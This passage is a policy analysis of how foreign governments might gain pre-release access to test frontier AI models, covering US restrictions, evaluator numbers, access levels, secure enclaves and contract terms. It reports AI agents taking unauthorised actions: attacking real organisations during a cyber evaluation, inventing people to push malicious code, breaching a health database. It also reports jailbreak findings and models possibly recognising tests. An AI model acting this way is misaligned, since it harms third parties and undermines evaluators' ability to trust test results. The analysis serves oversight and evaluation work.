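| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to approved partners | None before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Tested before launch |

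During the gap, AISI kept working with models it already had. On 28 September it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. American companies that use Astra had as much reason as British ones to want that finding.

### The case for American review first

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An earlier Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers. Whoever holds such a model first can look for flaws that nobody has repaired, and repairs take time. A government that expects its networks to be among the main targets has good reason to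 want a head start, even over its partners.

Foreign testers also tend to ask for the most dangerous version of a model. AISI wants models with their safeguards off, which is the version a thief would want too. Each additional site that holds or can reach that version is another place to attack. The Congressional Research Service sees this danger in the American scheme, since federal systems will gather sensitive details about models and cyber threats that malicious actors may try to steal. Sending similar material to testing offices in London or Tokyo adds to the danger, and the United States would not directly control how those offices were run.

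In the summer, an American model, Mythos 5, was among the agents that attacked real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation by AISI, a British government body. No public account links the incident to the September request, but it would have given American officials a strong example if they wanted to argue for caution about foreign testing.

The argument applies better to some of the September models than to others. Mythos 5.1 was going to a limited group of American organisations, so withholding it from foreigners kept it scarce. Once Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models were on general sale, foreign governments and criminals could use them too. Withholding the versions without safeguards still gave some protection, but much less than withholding a model that nobody outside the country could use.

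Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies do not have security that would stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. His warning supports arguments both for and against foreign testing. If the companies are already this vulnerable, a foreign institute with good security adds little risk, and improving the companies' security would do more to prevent theft than keeping allies out. However, the institute's copy could also be stolen. A careful government would make better security in both places a condition of access rather than refuse access.

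Excluding AISI also disadvantages the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If American agencies test alone, a smaller civilian team has to find everything in the time available. The NSA can add expertise, but outsiders cannot judge how much. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so both countries may be protected if AISI finds a flaw and reports it in time.

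Part of the official's explanation, that these are American companies, is closer to a claim of ownership than a concern about network security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued along these lines after the Mythos 5.1 decision. In The Next Web's summary of his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and it could see a British-led network of institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The lawyer Preston Byrne went further and suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it did not regulate online speech as it does. These were social media posts, not statements of government policy. If officials came to share Byrne's view, though, better locks and staff vetting would no longer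 be enough, and a foreign government would also have to change unrelated laws to get access.

### Why Britain's reversal does not help weaker partners

In early September, AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, the White House asked that access to new models be limited to Americans. AISI had done nothing publicly in those weeks to lose the administration's trust. A decision in Washington changed its access, and a later decision there reversed the change.

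The reversal, as reported, covers only Britain. No published rule sets out which governments qualify or what they must do first, so Japan or Kenya cannot identify conditions that Britain met and offer to meet them too. Only three days after the Telegraph's report, Anthropic said that Singapore had no priority access.

Britain also had bargaining advantages that most states lack: three years of results, a large testing team, close intelligence ties and a minister who could lobby to restore an earlier arrangement, which is easier than arguing for a new one. A small state would first have to persuade a developer, and then one of them would have to raise the matter with an administration that might never have considered it. The company risks annoying Washington just as much whichever foreign government it helps, but it benefits less from helping one with a new institute and few customers.

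Ties to Washington vary considerably, even among rich democracies. Australia and Canada are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain, New Zealand and the United States, so they already have secure channels to the NSA. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies but not Five Eyes members. Singapore is a close security partner without a defence treaty, and Kenya's ties are looser still. If the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director decide who gets access, these differences may matter more than the members' records in the Network's joint exercises. AISI had Mythos 5 at least six weeks before ENISA, which is consistent with closer partners getting access sooner. But the EU agency's talks may have been slow for other reasons, including its own procedures.

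The same decisions affect states that hoped to learn from Britain's tests. Australia agreed with Britain in May 2026 to share research findings, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint statement with Germany on AI safety in June. AISI cannot share findings about a new model it has no access to, and even when it has access, the United States might still object to its sharing the results with third countries. A government that relies on Britain therefore depends on US permission that it did not negotiate, and it may not be told when that permission ends.

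### China as a host state

China is the other main host state, and its government already has legal powers to review models before their public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Much of the rules' content deals with what a model says, including about politics. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a model kept for a company's own research can fall outside them. They give foreign governments no role in the review.

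In October 2026 China also published draft export controls on AI technologies. Depending on the final text, a developer might need approval before sending an unreleased model's parameters to a foreign institute. Testing over a connection to the developer's servers might be easier to allow, because the model would stay in China. American developers also have to choose between these methods, but the Chinese government has never publicly supported another state testing models before release.

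No foreign government is known to have tested a Chinese model before its release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as open-weight models. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. AISI has not announced any agreement with a Chinese developer like those it has with American developers.

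Foreign testers have so far managed without such agreements because Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their strongest models. A tester in Nairobi can download one on the same day as a tester in London, without Beijing's permission. The test comes too late to change the release, but a later Chinese export ban could not take away the downloaded copy. Washington, by contrast, cut foreigners off from Fable 5 while they were using it.

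This advantage would disappear if Chinese developers kept their best models closed. Foreign institutes would then need permission from the company and probably from Beijing, and many would also face objections at home. An American ally that asked to send staff into a Chinese laboratory, or accepted a secret Chinese model onto a government network, would have to justify the decision to its own security services and to Washington. A state close to neither power might find it easier to accept a Chinese offer of access, if one came.

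## Would more government evaluators make models safer?

A third or fourth government evaluator would probably make models safer if its team tested differently from the British and American ones. The case for admitting ten evaluators is weaker, because each newcomer finds fewer new faults than the last but is about as likely to leak. Supporters of wider access argue that new testers would find more faults, that states need warning, and that relying on someone else's judgement is dangerous. They also hope that states will accept limits on AI more readily if they can check the evidence.

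### Different testers, different faults

Red-teamers aim for what *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls coverage, a full view of the harm a system could do. Developers cannot easily achieve this alone. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) warn that the pace, scale and commercial pressure of the work can leave developers with blind spots. Wider access will help only if a new government team tests what nobody else has tested and the developer fixes the problems it finds.

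CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out that national institutes can use security information that others lack. Some can also test models in the languages in which the joint exercises found weaker safeguards.

There is good evidence that outsiders find faults that developers miss. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. In June, The Stack quoted Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, as saying that he and a colleague had obtained malicious answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes make the model carry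 out several harmful steps in a row. The systems differ, so the hours are not directly comparable, but a new method seems to have mattered more than extra time with the old ones.

It is harder to show that a second outside evaluator finds what the first one missed. The closest case is Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June after AISI had attacked it. Within days, researchers at Amazon had found a way round its safeguards. Neither team has published a full list of its findings, so AISI may already have known of the weakness. When CAISI found the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, AISI was working on the product's biological safeguards, so the two were examining different parts of it. In a direct test, two governments would search the same unreleased model separately and compare their findings. No government appears to have published such a test.

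Amazon's discovery also supports the main reply to this argument, that testing released models may be enough. Amazon was not a government evaluator, and it found the weakness after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how outsiders should report flaws, makes a broader case for independent testing, citing a larger pool of researchers, wider expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and faster responses to new problems. It criticises policy debates for concentrating on pre-release tests by developers and their contractors.

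The reply is convincing for many faults in safeguards, which a developer can patch. It is less convincing for dangerous abilities, because the filters on a commercial product hide them. In *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor wrote that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, another private evaluator, had received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions before deployment. A developer could hand over a version without safeguards after launch. A foreign team could then measure its abilities reliably without delaying the product, but the public would already have the model if the result was alarming.

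### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has one serious fault, and each evaluator independently has a 0.3 chance of finding it and a 0.01 chance of leaking something damaging. The chance that *n* evaluators all miss the fault is 0.7<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>. These numbers are invented, so the table shows only how the two chances grow with *n*.

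| Evaluators | Chance of finding the fault, independent methods | Chance of finding the fault, shared blind spot | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 2% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 9.6% |

If the evaluators use independent methods, the second adds 21 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, and the tenth adds 1.2. Each adds about one point to the chance of a leak. The right number of evaluators therefore depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with a missed fault. If a leak did ten times as much harm, a fourth evaluator would be just worth admitting, but not a fifth.

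In the "shared blind spot" column, the evaluators are no longer independent. They all use the same method, which cannot detect half of all possible faults, and each finds a detectable fault with probability 0.6. A single evaluator still has a 30% chance of finding a given fault, but ten together have only a 50% chance, and a hundred would have the same chance.

Real institutes probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Several use AISI's Inspect software, and the Network's members have worked hard to align their methods. Shared methods let governments compare results, but they also make it more likely that they all miss the same flaws. A new institute would add more if it kept records in the common format but devised its own attacks.

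States can reduce the risk of leaks in two ways. Ten governments could send staff to one joint team at one secure site. If the larger staff raised that site's chance of a leak to 2%, the total risk would be 2% instead of 9.6%. Or ten separate teams could use the model through the developer's servers and keep no copy. If this cut each team's chance of a leak to 0.2%, the total would again be about 2%. A joint team could lose some of the variety that justified inviting ten countries, however, because people who work side by side tend to settle on the same methods.

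### Time to prepare defences

A state that learned early what a new model could do might warn its hospitals and banks before attackers had the model. This assumes that a release can quickly strengthen attackers, that a few weeks' notice is useful, and that a government has to test the model to get that notice.

AISI's hacking results support the first assumption. The second is only partly true. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that cyber defence will take years to catch up with AI. A bank can fix particular flaws in a few weeks, but it would need early access to the model to find them.

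The third assumption is the weakest, because governments can share a warning without sharing a model. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a new discovery threatened encryption algorithms in current use. The US National Security Agency had attributed recent discoveries of this kind to AI companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British agency had learned of the new discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency could prepare using the finding alone, without access to the model behind it.

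However, warnings, like access, can be limited to close partners. Britain got that warning as a close intelligence partner, and its agency would not name the algorithms in public. A government outside those channels therefore knew that some encryption was weaker than expected, but not which systems to replace first.

Companies' own warnings can also come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database in June 2026, but the public did not learn of it until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September. In October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reported that Singapore and other countries had asked the companies to tell them about incidents in real time. Shanmugam found the companies generally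 cooperative but called the matter "a work in progress". Early testing would not have filled this gap, because an Australian team with its own copy of the model could not have seen what OpenAI's agents were doing elsewhere. A duty to report incidents would have helped more.

### Whose judgement of the risk?

Anyone who calls a model safe enough is also deciding how much risk other people should bear. Developers and host states now make that decision, and their interests may differ from those of a country whose power grid might be attacked. Supporters of wider access therefore conclude that a state needs its own evaluators.

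Informed people disagreed widely about Fable 5, and a foreign ministry with no testers could not tell which assessment to believe. Davies described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Anthropic regarded the jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor. The US government took Amazon's finding seriously enough to ban foreign users on 12 June. Yet Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the ban, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

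The American order also cut off South Korean organisations from Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, although South Korea had no part in the judgement behind it. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had received the model earlier that month. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* uses the same episode to warn countries against depending on foreign technology, since a supplier's government can restrict access or withdraw a licence.

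But early access for testing would come from the same supplier. A Korean evaluator would have lost Fable 5 the same day Korean customers did. It would have kept its trained staff and any results it already had, but Korea would still have depended on Washington for access to the next model.

Access also does little to make a weak evaluator independent. Charnock and colleagues explain that when testers can only question a model, the results depend heavily on the techniques they use to draw out its abilities. A small team with only a few days will probably borrow the developer's instructions and tools, and may just reproduce the developer's result. If the public then takes that result for an independent finding, the test has made people more confident without adding any evidence.

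An experienced institute can offer a second opinion on a developer's results. In Anthropic's simulations, severely harmful actions fell from about 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test. In that case, the lower figure is much weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use. A government that reads only the developer's figures may not learn that the reason for the improvement is disputed.

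### Agreeing on limits

On 15 October 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued that a few powerful states and companies should not monopolise the rules for technologies that affect everyone. *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) quotes his call for a "shared, unvarnished, bald assessment of the risks", followed by common norms. He had small and developing countries in mind as well as large ones. In Chee's account he did not ask for access to unreleased models, but supporters of wider access can build on his argument. Every country would have to give something up to limit AI. States without a frontier developer may suspect the leaders of wanting limits to protect their lead, and might be less suspicious if their own experts had seen the danger.

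This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Institutes reconciled some of their scores in the Network's first exercise, but that does not show that governments would agree on what to give up. Governments might also trust a joint panel that examined the results of a few strong institutes, without each government testing the model.

The states most likely to get access are allies such as Australia and Japan, whose agreement to a limit on frontier models would be easier to win than China's but would matter less. Such a limit would do little if China stayed outside it. China now has its own institute, according to CEPA, but Washington is very unlikely to let that institute test an unreleased American model.

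Access also doesn't give a state any power over the release. Davies published his Fable 5 results on launch day after more than two days of work, so AISI had evidently broken some of the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic described the jailbreak in the model's documentation and released the model anyway. The company may have been right, since it had other layers of defence. But a government that reported a danger and then saw the launch go ahead might trust the system less.

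### Singapore's case for controlled access

Some governments outside the leading powers also want to limit who gets the strongest models. Shanmugam argued for limits on 13 October, at the conference where he asked companies for faster warnings. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that someone asked him whether governments and the general public should have cutting-edge AI cybersecurity tools. He answered that AI in the wrong hands could cause widespread havoc and even physical damage. He argued that a government that accepts this would not automatically make such tools widely available, and would set a framework for who could use them and on what conditions. He compared them to powerful weapon systems, which states control for good reason.

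He had reason to care about access. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) describes a national strategy, launched the same day he spoke, that relies on having good models for defence. He also acknowledged that every country now depends on the big technology companies. He thought few people should hold the most dangerous tools, but every affected government should hear quickly when something goes wrong. This is consistent with the position Balakrishnan took two days later, because a small state can want both a say in the rules and strict rules.

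Shanmugam was talking about people who would use the tools, but his argument could support either restricting or granting access for people who would test them. Evaluators often want a version without safeguards, which he would have most reason to control. But they are also a small, identifiable group that a government can vet, and his framework allows for such a group. He did not say who should run it. If Washington alone chose the members, Singapore might be left out of a system whose principle it supports.

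### What each extra evaluator costs

Leaks can take several forms. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks in giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model itself
- reconstruction of its abilities from what testers learn
- tampering with the model
- knowledge of how to bypass its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after the test should have ended

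Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, so it does not directly estimate the risk from governments. But several of these failures could happen to any team, including one that only types questions into a model. A new institute that manages passwords carefully and sets accounts to expire could be safer than a famous one that does neither. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

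Some duplicated work is useful, so duplication is a smaller problem than it seems. A second team can catch a mistake in the first team's code, and a developer finds it harder to publish only its best runs when others can repeat them. Duplication wastes time when ten teams ask the same staff the same questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison at the company and common standards for the terms of access, which would shorten negotiations.

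The length of the delay depends on whether governments test one after another or at the same time. If ten governments each took the 20 business days (four weeks) that the EU's code recommends, one after another, they would delay the launch by 40 weeks. If they all tested at once, the delay would be four weeks, but the developer would have to support ten teams during its busiest period. Few companies would accept either arrangement voluntarily. Two or three teams with different specialities would be much easier to accommodate.

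A test can also produce dangerous material, such as transcripts with details about pathogens or ways round a safeguard, and every institute that keeps them is a potential target for theft. Developers can remove details that are unnecessary to the results, or restrict the most sensitive reports to teams with strong security. Tests can also go wrong, even when experienced staff run them. In AISI's cyber evaluation last summer, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that Ticong describes. In one case, an agent invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. Another institute might be less able to notice such a problem.

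Skilled testers are scarce, and demand for them is growing. CEPA counts Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the Network began. New institutes increase the supply of testers if they train new people, but if they hire from AISI and CAISI, they spread the same people across more offices. In the invented example, suppose that dividing the staff of two institutes among ten cut each one's chance of finding the fault from 0.3 to 0.07. The ten together would then find it 52% of the time, about as often as the original two, but there would be ten places to protect instead of two.

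Governments may also use findings for political ends, or act on a finding before anyone knows how serious it is. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the ban and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in the report. While the ban was in force, CNAS noted that the severity of the finding was still in dispute. News reports also attributed the order to a different concern, that a group linked to China had gained access. If ten governments were testing models, a minister who wanted to keep out a foreign product or protect a local one would have more findings to choose from.

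An agreed scale of severity would make this harder. Anthropic and CNAS have each proposed one, and both would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of harmful request it unlocks, what it adds to abilities people already have, and how easily others could get hold of it. More evaluators could also help, because a second government that can repeat a test can show that an alarming result is trivial or a reassuring one is wrong. In June, Anthropic, its partners and the US government did most of the checking, and customers abroad waited 18 days for the controls to end.

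## How could access be given without giving up the model?

A developer can let outsiders test a model thoroughly without giving them its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did so in 2025. A foreign institute that didn't ask for a copy would still have to agree with the developer on how deeply its testers may probe the model, where the model runs and who can read the test questions.

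### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can query or inspect | Answers and written reasoning, from versions with and without safeguards and from earlier stages of training | The probability of each word, the filters' verdicts, and the model's behaviour after retraining on the testers' own data | The model's internal signals, which testers can read and alter, and the filters themselves |
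| What the developer tells them | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, how well the safeguards perform, and brief statements about its own tests | The product's settings and the detailed methods of its own tests | A breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
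| What the results can support | Basic assurance that there are no obvious weaknesses | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards fail | The most accurate estimate, including of hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance |

Charnock and colleagues think Level 1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and Level 2 a release with a significant jump in ability. Level 3 might suit a model that is a step change, if the decision to release it depends on the results. They match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

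At Level 1, a tester who finds nothing has not proved much. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in every 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999<sup>300</sup>). At Level 2, the tester can read the probabilities that the model assigns to words and use them to estimate how likely the answer is, without waiting for it to appear. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour), are very hard to find by asking questions, however long the test lasts.

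In practice, access mixes the levels. In 2025 AISI saw Anthropic's classifier scores, which belong to Level 2, but sometimes had far less time than Level 1 provides. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have not tried Level 3 methods on a closed model, but they think developers could offer Level 2 today. A new institute would probably do better to ask for Level 1 and the full 20 days, because testers need time to use deeper access and it exposes more of the developer's secrets. For instance, word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

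### Five ways to arrange a test

The levels don't specify where the testers work or whose machines they use. The table compares five arrangements, none of which gives the foreign institute the weights.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Who can see the answers | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote account | Developer | Testers and developer | Testers and developer | The developer, not to keep or train on the questions; the testers, to protect their passwords |
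| Testing on site | Developer, or a host institute that has a copy | Testers and usually the site's owner | The same people | The visitors, and whoever checks what they take home |
| Test set sent to a host institute | Developer or host | Sender and host, and the developer if the host tests remotely | Host; the sender sees what the terms allow | The host, to run the test properly and keep it secret |
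| Secure enclave | Developer, and the sealed enclave during the test | Testers | Whoever the two sides choose | The chip maker and cloud company, not to collude; the authors of the software |
| Joint team with seconded staff | Developer or host | The team, and often the developer | The team, and often the developer | The host's vetting, and the seconded staff |

The simplest way to give access is through remote accounts. The developer sets up a private connection, names the people who may use it and gives each account an expiry date. From their own offices, the testers send questions to the model, which runs on the developer's servers, and receive its answers. The developer keeps a record of who asked what.

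That record protects the developer, but it also gives the developer a copy of the test questions. If the questions end up in training data, later models may score well because they were trained on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A contract can forbid training on the questions, but the tester can't easily check whether the developer complies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. The tester also has to take the developer's word that the model being tested is the one it plans to release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), methods for detecting changed weights from outside are still emerging, and few researchers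 have studied how to detect changes to filters or standing instructions.

Testers can instead work on the developer's premises. The developer vets them, provides a room and machines, supervises their work and checks what they take away. In March 2026, a staff member of the private evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also describes a six-day visit to OpenAI in July and August by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Although they were on site, the investigators could not query the model involved.

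The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Those evaluators are meant to check the companies' own safety practices, whereas a foreign institute might want to measure a new model's abilities. Visitors may also come across trade secrets by accident, and American developers would have to consider export rules before showing a model to foreign visitors. Testing at a host institute's site, such as AISI's offices in London, would mean the developer didn't have to receive visitors, but export rules might still apply.

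In the third design, the foreign institute writes the questions, simulated tools, settings and grading rules, and sends them to a host institute that already has access. The host checks the code, runs the test and returns whatever its agreement with the developer allows. The developer has no new people to vet. However, the result depends on the host's effort, as it did in the Network's 2024 reading test, so the foreign institute would need to specify the instructions to the model exactly. The host would also give up some of its limited time with the model.

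The fourth design uses a secure enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the process:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The only special power this gives the renter is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. Each side checks that it matches the software it expected.
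3. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test set, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the institute uploads its questions and test code, all over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out secret parts, as long as the software confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
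6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose and shuts down.

The cloud company cannot read the data because the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. The fingerprint is hard to forge because the chip signs it with a key derived from secret numbers burned in at the factory. To break both protections, the cloud company and the chip maker would normally have to work together. But an attacker might find a flaw in the software, or infer secrets from side effects such as how long a computation takes.

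The last design brings foreign staff into the host's own team. A tester from Nairobi might join AISI for six months, pass its vetting and work under its agreements with developers. The tester would then go home with new skills and whatever findings the host had cleared. Keeping the work at a single site also reduces the risk of leaks. The hardest problem is divided loyalty, since a seconded official might learn of a danger to Kenya and be forbidden to tell the Kenyan government. The terms should therefore include an emergency channel for the host to warn the official's government without giving the details.

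### What the enclave trials achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the enclave design with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. AISI and Anthropic each ran a server, and OpenMined's PySyft software connected both servers to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an NVIDIA H100 AI chip. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five entries from CAMEL Biology, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's secret test set. A researcher wrote the test code using dummy versions of the model and the entries, and AISI and Anthropic approved it. The enclave then fetched the real model and entries, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

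*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. OpenMined reports that, with everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the machines needed 1 minute and 11 seconds. The two totals are compatible, though they may cover different parts of the work. Both are for five biology questions, so they give little idea of how long a full evaluation would take.

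The set-up hid the biology questions from Anthropic and the weights from AISI. The questions and weights were already public, so neither side risked exposing a secret. Anthropic could still read the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in an unreleased model.

A second trial, in 2026, used model weights and test questions that were actually secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. Singapore's safety institute brought private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft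 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

Singapore has therefore tested a closed model on terms that protected both sides. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had been on sale since 2025, so this was not pre-deployment access. The protection also had gaps. Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so outsiders could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's certificate, on Google's cloud, so the testers still relied partly on the company whose model they were testing.

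Size is the main technical obstacle to using enclaves for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips, not counting working memory. Those chips must exchange data, and the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues want researchers to address this risk before anyone uses large clusters. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes enclaves that ran on ordinary processors, also reports that smaller or compressed models had to be used because memory was limited.

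Encryption itself slows a model only slightly. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the slowdown on recent NVIDIA chips below 7% for most queries, and near zero for larger models. The human steps take much longer, because lawyers must agree on terms and engineers must review code. These delays would most affect testers who develop attacks by trial and error, since they may need a new approval each time they change their code.

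An enclave also needs a guarded building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the hardware is not secure by design against an attacker who can physically reach it. A developer would probably refuse to place an unreleased model in an enclave at an unfamiliar data centre, and prefer its own cloud or one that both sides trust. Beers and Toner think researchers have solved the fundamental problems and engineering work remains. Trials moved from GPT-2 to a commercial Gemini model in less than two years, which supports their view, but nobody has yet published a trial on a model that needs many chips.

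### A Kenyan fraud test in 30 days

Suppose a developer gives a Kenyan team 30 days, or about 21 working days, to find out whether an unreleased model will help with fraud in Kiswahili. The American order gives Washington's own reviewers at most the same 30 days. The team, which wrote fraud tasks for the Network's third exercise, brings 200 new ones. In one, the model must write a message impersonating a mobile-money agent. The team runs each task five times and collects 1,000 answers.

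People have to grade the answers, because automated graders were unreliable in Kiswahili in that exercise. At 12 minutes each, 1,000 answers take 200 hours, or 10 working days for four graders who each grade for five hours a day. These workloads and the days in the table are invented. The days in the table assume that the two sides signed the terms and finished vetting before the window opened.

| Design | Days to prepare | Days to run | Days to grade | Days left |
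|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote account | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Developer's site | 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Test set sent to AISI | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Secure enclave | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Two Kenyan staff seconded to AISI | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

With a remote account, the team works from Nairobi and has eight days to try new attacks and check whether the developer's fixes work. But the developer can see the tasks, so Kenya might save some for testing the next model.

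Testing at the developer's site costs more than the table shows. If the answers are not allowed to leave the building, all four graders must travel there and stay for most of the month. One delayed visa would cut grading capacity by a quarter.

If Kenya sends its tasks to AISI, someone still has to grade the answers in Kiswahili. The developer would need to let AISI send the answers to Nairobi, or AISI would have to rely on automated graders. Five days might be enough for a short second round of testing, if AISI still had the model and time to spare.

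An enclave would keep the tasks secret and could send the answers only to the Kenyan graders. It suits a fixed set of tasks with simulated tools, because such a test needs no internet connection. Today an enclave would work only if the model were small enough to run inside it.

The two seconded staff start immediately but take twice as long to grade, which leaves no time to check a repair. They could save 10 days by halving the test to 100 tasks, but if the model helped with 10% of tasks, the margin of error would grow from about 4 percentage points to about 6.

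For this test, the remote account seems best because it leaves the most time and a leaked fraud task would do limited harm. The team mainly needs to know whether the model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, so it could test the version planned for release rather than a copy with the safeguards off. A team with secret questions about biological weapons would have good reason to prefer an enclave, or a host institute whose staff have security clearance.

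### The terms of a contract

The Kenyan test would fit into 30 days only because the two sides had already agreed on the terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend contract templates so that lawyers do not have to start from scratch each time. The starting points below combine their advice with other proposals and precedents, adapted for a foreign government.

| Term | A possible starting point |
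|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Proof of skill and secure working, and a stated purpose for the test |
| Vetting | Named staff; checks that both governments accept; a waiting period before anyone joins a competitor |
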